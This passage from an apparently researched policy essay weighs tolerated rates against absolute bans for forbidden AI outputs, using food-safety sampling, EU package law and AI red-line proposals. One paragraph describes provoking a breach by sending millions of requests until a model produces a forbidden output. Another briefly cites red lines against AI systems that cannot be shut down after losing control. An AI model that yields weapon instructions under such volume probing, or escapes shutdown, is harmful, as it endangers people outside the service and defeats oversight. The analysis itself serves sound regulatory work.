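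With 100,000 outputs, the accuser would need 133, and would almost always catch a model at twice the limit. Governments that want both few false accusations and reliable detection therefore need to agree on access as well as a limit. Testers abroad can often send that many prompts to a public chatbot, but not to a model that a government uses only internally.

The states could also allow milder responses on weaker evidence. US law already does something like this for imported gloves. FDA says it may refuse entry to a shipment that "appears" from examination to be adulterated, and that failing the sampling plan is enough. Under an AI agreement, a state could be entitled to ask for an explanation and further testing after 11 forbidden outputs in 10,000, while a formal accusation would require 22. A state exactly at the limit would face such a request about 42 percent of the time, so requests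 would have to be routine enough that nobody treated them as accusations.

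## Whether a forbidden AI output should have a tolerated rate

The licensing and treaty examples began with a legal limit of one forbidden output in 1,000. Anyone who thinks a single forbidden output is already a breach would reject that limit, whoever had to prove the breach. The argument for a limit above zero runs as follows:

1. Nobody can show that a useful model will never produce the forbidden output.
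2. One forbidden output is weak evidence of the model's underlying rate or of its developer's carelessness.
3. A legitimate authority can set a rate that balances the harm against what developers can achieve.
4. A breach should therefore mean exceeding that rate.

Similar reasoning works well for insect fragments in chocolate. It is less convincing when the output could help somebody kill thousands of people.

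### Proving that a model will never fail

Testing cannot prove a rate of zero, because even a sample with no forbidden outputs leaves an upper bound above zero. The alternative is mathematical proof, which engineers have managed for small neural networks, such as a 300-neuron system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Levy and Perl report that one exact method took hours on networks of this size and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger problems. They consider such proofs impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and language models are far larger.

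Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give a more basic reason. Aircraft designers know what each part is for, but a language model's structure comes from fitting billions of numbers to data, so its developer has no complete blueprint from which to derive a guarantee.

Because a model's text is partly random, any forbidden answer has some chance of appearing, unless the software excludes the least likely fragments of text. That chance may be too small to need a tolerance. If an answer is 100 fragments long and the model gives each fragment a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of that exact answer is one in 10³⁰⁰. But nobody can reliably tell which forbidden answers are that unlikely and which appear once in a million attempts.

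However, a law can forbid something without requiring proof that it will never happen. Nobody can prove that a lorry driver will never drive drunk, but a driver who does so even once has broken the law. A state could likewise let developers release models without a guarantee and hold them liable for every forbidden output. The lack of proof is a good reason not to make developers certify that a model will never produce a forbidden output, but it doesn't settle what should count as a breach.

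A defect is also unavoidable only once somebody decides to sell the product. People have to eat, so the FDA could hardly ban all food containing insect fragments, but nobody has to release a particular AI model. OpenAI has accepted this in principle. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, quotes the company's policy for models with a critical level of hacking ability, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The US Navy applies a similar rule to submarines. Under its SUBSAFE program, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, a submarine is certified only if verifiable evidence shows that it meets the safety requirements, regardless of who did the work or how well.

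If regulators applied the Navy's approach to every forbidden output, no developer could supply the required evidence, so all general-purpose models would stay off the market and society would lose whatever good they do. But developers usually have options between releasing a model unchanged and withholding it, such as removing a feature, limiting access to vetted users or building a narrower product. A model that only translates weather reports, for example, can be useful with almost no chance of explaining how to make nerve gas. Before accepting a defect as unavoidable, a regulator should therefore ask what the public would lose if the developer removed the feature that causes it.

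### What one forbidden output reveals

Suppose a careful developer's model produces a forbidden output once in ten million replies, and a careless developer's model does so once in 10,000. Each model gives a million replies a day. After 30 days, the careful developer should expect three forbidden outputs and the careless one 3,000. The careful developer has a 95 percent chance of at least one, so under a flat ban both developers would very probably be in breach within a month, although one model produces forbidden outputs 1,000 times as often as the other.

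A single failure also leaves the rate very uncertain. If a tester finds one forbidden output in 10,000, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 395,000 to one in 1,800.

Yet one failure can be strong evidence in a short test of a model that should almost never fail. Suppose a regulator sends each of the two models 1,000 requests. The careless developer's model has a 9.5 percent chance of producing at least one forbidden output, and the careful developer's has a 0.01 percent chance, so a failure is about 950 times as likely from the careless developer's model. If the regulator had thought the two kinds of developer equally common, a failure would make it 99.9 percent sure that it was dealing with the careless kind. One failure in a month of public use of a large service would barely change its opinion.

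The more serious objection to a tolerated rate is that the rule may exist to prevent even a single event. If a model helps somebody release a pathogen, a low failure rate does not lessen the harm to the victims, and that harm matters regardless of what the event reveals about the model. Military purchasers made a similar distinction when they let an inspector reject a lot for one critical defect.

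This objection is strongest when the output is itself the harm, as with a sexual image of a child. Weapon instructions usually cause harm only if somebody acts on them, and most people who receive them will lack the materials, skill or intention. Touzet and colleagues argue for this reason that a measure of what a model can do is only one input to an estimate of risk. Still, a regulator has to act before knowing which instructions somebody will use.

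A flat ban also lets other people deliberately cause a breach. Someone who sends three million requests to a model with a failure rate of one in a million has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden output. A business rival could do this with a simple program, and so could a state looking for a reason to accuse another of breaking a treaty. A flat ban with heavy penalties would also discourage developers from searching their own records. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for security incidents would have been much riskier if each discovery had brought an automatic fine.

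Both problems come from attaching a fixed penalty to each event. A law could instead treat one grave output as a breach that requires the developer to report it, preserve the records and correct the cause. Investigators would then base the penalty on what the developer knew and which safeguards it used. This would keep the ban on every such output while allowing for cases where a careful developer has one.

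Existing reporting systems may not be ready for this. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in jurisdictions that influence AI policy but don't host a leading developer. They found gaps that other researchers had already identified in California and the EU. The rules did not require near misses to be reported, and they provided no way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

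### Who may set the rate

A developer that releases an imperfect model has already accepted some failure rate, whether or not it has calculated it. The best argument for a public limit is that it takes this decision away from the developer. Levy and Perl want an authority to set the limit before testing begins, and they compare it to a speed limit. Society accepts the accidents that still happen at the permitted speed because people want to travel. They call an AI limit the same kind of decision, "explicit rather than implicit, and therefore more honest". They also say that the authority must set the limit through a process it can defend to the people affected, and that those people should be able to contest the limit later.

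The comparison with speed limits only partly helps their case. Society tolerates a rate of road deaths, but a driver breaks the law by speeding once, even if nobody is hurt. The law regulates what drivers do, and the accident rate is a consequence. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule on the safeguards a developer must use, without setting a permitted number of forbidden outputs.

Raman and colleagues recommend that governments and companies work out thresholds with many interested groups, add a safety margin and aim for "good, not perfect" limits. The advice is sensible for a new technology, but an authority that gives too much weight to feasibility may simply approve what the industry already does, as the USDA did with *Salmonella* in ground turkey.

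The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how hard it is to agree on a number. Raman and colleagues report that under its second draft, from December 2024, developers were to state when they would stop work, either because they could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level" or because they had not appropriately mitigated risks already below that level. The second condition resembles the FDA's rule that manufacturers must keep reducing defects even when their food is within the limit. But the passage gives no figure for an unacceptable level. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code also calls on developers to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Two developers could therefore follow the same instruction and accept very different risks.

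The EU AI Act takes both approaches. It bans some uses of AI as an "unacceptable risk" and requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of other uses.

### People who never agreed to the risk

A tolerated rate for insults mostly exposes people who use a chatbot and benefit from it, and they can decide that its help is worth an occasional insult. Tolerating some rate of weapon instructions exposes everyone, including people who may die in an attack planned with a chatbot they never used.

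Governments impose risks on people who haven't individually agreed to them, such as when they license power stations or allow lorries to drive past schools. Elections, public hearings and the right to sue partly make up for the missing consent, but they mostly serve people within one country. Schwab and colleagues note that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while people everywhere bear the risks. None of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. If Washington or Beijing set a tolerated rate, people in Kenya or Brazil would bear the risk without having had a vote on it.

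An international agreement would reduce this problem, but the diplomats negotiating it would find it hard to publicly defend any permitted number of weapon instructions.

### One in a million across a billion outputs a day

Even with a legal limit of one failure per million outputs, a service that produces a billion outputs a day could stay within the limit and still produce 1,000 forbidden outputs a day, or 365,000 a year. If use grew tenfold, so would the number of forbidden outputs the law allowed.

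An authority could instead cap the total number of forbidden outputs. The table compares a fixed rate of one in a million with a cap of ten a day. The last column gives the number of clean tests a developer would need before release, under the zero-failure rule, to show with 95 percent confidence that it could meet the cap.

| Outputs per day | Forbidden outputs per day at one in a million | Highest rate that meets a cap of ten a day | Clean tests needed |
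|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A cap on the number of forbidden outputs limits the total harm, but the largest services would have to meet rates far too low to test before release. They could count forbidden outputs afterwards if they had a judge that could find ten among a billion. A separate cap for each company would let the total grow as new companies entered the market, so the authority would have to divide a national total among them.

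A supporter of fixed rates can reply that the benefits of a service grow with its use too. If a million people get useful medical advice for every one who gets a dangerous answer, doubling the number of users changes neither that ratio nor the risk to each user. This is a good reply when the users bear the risk, but it is much weaker for weapon instructions, because people outside the service face more danger as it grows and may get little in return.

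Many small harms can also escape notice when officials consider each one separately. Schwab and colleagues report that incident rules generally lack a way to add up related incidents that are each too minor to report. Under such rules, a chatbot could give slightly harmful advice 1,000 times a day without any case reaching the authorities. A rate threshold would help because someone would have to count the cases to apply it.

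### Conduct forbidden "under any circumstances"

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviors that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the goal of getting governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations support it. A briefing from the Inter-Parliamentary Union describes the call's aim as "categorical prohibitions" on what people may build AI to do or use it for.

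Supporters of an absolute prohibition worry chiefly about harm that nobody can undo. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". A tolerated rate depends on that chance, since an authority has to count failures and adjust the limit. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines to arms control, humanitarian law and "the ethics of absolute constraints". The treaties against chemical and biological weapons set no acceptable number of attacks. Supporters of a prohibition think publishing a tolerated rate would turn it into a quota, much as critics of the AQL said it gave suppliers a licence to deliver defective goods.

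A rate of zero is hard to prove, but that doesn't refute this view. The campaign points out that the body enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The ban is absolute even though inspectors can confirm only that a state has destroyed what it declared, and can't prove that it has hidden nothing.

Most of the campaign's examples also concern choices that people make, so sampling theory hardly applies to them and they don't need a tolerated rate. For example, a government either gives an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or doesn't, and a developer either builds a system that it can't shut down after losing control or doesn't.

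A prohibition is harder to define when it depends on a model's outputs. One such prohibition would forbid deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. If a model gives usable instructions once in ten million attempts, a regulator has to decide whether it facilitates weapons development. If any chance of giving such instructions counts, the ban probably covers every capable general-purpose model. If not, "facilitate" implies a threshold, even if nobody writes it down. An absolute ban on choosing an outcome is easy to follow, but extending it to any risk of that outcome would rule out almost everything, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of causing disaster.

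The campaign calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" and "shared thresholds", and leaves exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The Future Society, a policy group, is one of the two organisations that manage the campaign. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes private meetings on how to establish "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds". At least some supporters therefore want both a ban and a measurement. The two are compatible if the threshold determines when there is enough evidence that a developer has crossed the line, without permitting anyone to approach it.

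Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They warn that such rules can be enforced only after harm occurs. This is a serious weakness when the harm is irreversible, and preventing irreversible harm is the main reason for having red lines.

### Researchers' doubts about precise lines

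For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could improve AI. The participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Regulators can easily check whether a model has passed a set score on a coding test, but they may learn little from that score about whether AI progress is getting out of control.

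Others worried about timing and enforcement. One participant expected fixed limits to look "pretty silly" in hindsight and feared they would block harmless progress. Another called verification "a nightmare". A former employee of a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude public rule is hard to manipulate. Five participants clearly preferred rules that require companies to disclose what they are doing.

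The sample was small and not random, as Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and only 25 took part. The questions were also about automated AI research, where any measurable threshold is a proxy for a danger that hasn't yet occurred. A count of forbidden outputs can measure harm much more directly. If the law forbids sexual images of children, for example, each confirmed image is itself a violation. A count of weapon instructions is again a proxy, because a judge may count an alarming but useless answer and miss a dull one that works.

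A tolerated rate and an absolute ban both require someone to define the forbidden output, and a badly chosen definition would undermine either one. These doubts are therefore no reason to prefer a tolerated rate to a ban.

### How package law combines an average with an absolute limit

The law on packaged goods uses both a tolerated rate and a flat ban. A machine that fills bags of rice can't put exactly 500 grams in each, so the EU has three requirements for packages that carry its ℮ mark. EUR-Lex's *Pre-packed products*, the EU's summary, states that the packages in a batch must contain at least the stated quantity on average, and that only a very limited proportion may fall short by more than a set amount, the "tolerable negative error". The third requirement, in the directive itself, is that no package may carry the mark if its shortfall is more than twice that error.

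Suppose the tolerable error for a 500-gram bag is 15 grams. The bags must then average at least 500 grams, few may hold less than 485, and none with the mark may hold less than 470. The directive's list of requirements says the proportion below 485 grams must be small enough for the batch to pass a specified sampling test, but gives no percentage. A sampling test therefore defines compliance, as it does for medical gloves.

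US inspectors also check both the average and individual packages. Handbook 133 (NIST, 2026), the guide to checking packages, sets out a requirement for each, along with a "maximum allowable variation". *K. Floren Proposal* (Floren, 2025), a draft amendment to the US text, gives the example of a sample that might fail because its average is too low or because several packages fall short by more than the allowable variation. The limit at twice the tolerable error comes from the EU directive.

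The three EU requirements prevent different kinds of cheating. Without the average requirement, a packer could set the machine to 490 grams and short-change nearly every customer by an amount too small to count as an error. Without a limit on individual shortfalls, the packer could offset very light bags with heavy ones. The absolute limit protects whoever would otherwise get the worst bag.

That last limit is demanding. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with an average of exactly 500 grams, and 2.5 percent of bags are below 485. About 44 bags in every million will then be below 470. The packer could reduce this to one in a million by adding about six grams to the average bag, or could weigh every bag and remove the light ones. Similarly, an AI developer can make the model more cautious, so that it refuses more harmless requests, or check every output with a filter. But a scale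 can measure rice far more reliably than a filter can recognise a dangerous answer. The EU directive requires inspectors to measure the contents of a package to within a fifth of the tolerable error, which is three grams in this example. Few AI judges could meet a comparable standard when forbidden outputs are rare.

The average requirement doesn't carry over to AI. Across many purchases, an overfilled bag makes up for a light one, but helpful answers to other people don't compensate the victim of a harmful one. Averaging would also let developers dilute harmful outputs with harmless ones, a practice food law forbids for contaminated food. A regulator could still usefully copy the limit on moderate failures and the absolute limit on severe ones, but would need a scale of severity as clear as grams, with examples of outputs at each level.

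Other industries also combine the two approaches. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found fixed requirements alongside probability estimates in all five. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The submarine safety program SUBSAFE excludes probabilities from certification because nobody can verify them, though engineers have used them to study the fire risk of new lithium-ion batteries. Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI but acknowledge that firm guarantees will be difficult while developers can't fully explain how their models work.

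The aircraft rule requires that an aircraft can cope when an engine fails, which is more achievable than guaranteeing that engines never fail. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that it can stop a service within minutes, or that a filter blocks every item in a fixed set of known weapon instructions. An inspector can check either requirement directly and give a clear pass or fail, even though the model's rate of forbidden outputs remains uncertain.

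### Matching the rule to the output

The choice of rule should depend on how bad one output is, whether anyone can undo the harm, and who bears it.

| Output or conduct | Suitable rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rude remarks and minor breaches of content policy | Rate | One does little harm, and the user can complain or leave |
| False statements that damage a person's reputation | Rate, with a duty to correct each known case | The victim may not use the service, but a correction can repair some of the harm |
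| Encouraging a user to commit suicide | Both | One case can be fatal, while the rate shows whether the safeguards work |
| Usable instructions for a weapon of mass destruction | Both, with a cap on the total | One answer could contribute to irreversible harm, and the danger to outsiders grows with use |
| Sexual images of children | Single event | Each image is itself the harm |
| An AI agent's attack on a real organisation | Single event for the attack, rate for early steps | Many early steps are harmless, but the attack has a victim |
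| Giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons | Flat ban | A government makes this choice deliberately, so there is no rate to estimate |

Even under a single-event rule, an image generator would need to complete a set number of tests without producing a forbidden image before release. Passing would give the developer no defence if the model later produced one, although a good testing record could reduce the penalty.

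For outputs that need both rules, the developer should have to report and correct each case, however low the overall rate. If the rate exceeds the limit, the regulator should be able to restrict the whole service, even if investigators haven't linked it to a death.

The categories also depend on the setting. A false statement about a drug dose may be a minor error in a trivia game, but it could kill a hospital patient. A regulator would therefore have to classify outputs separately for each kind of service, and review the classifications when developers use an existing model for a more dangerous purpose.
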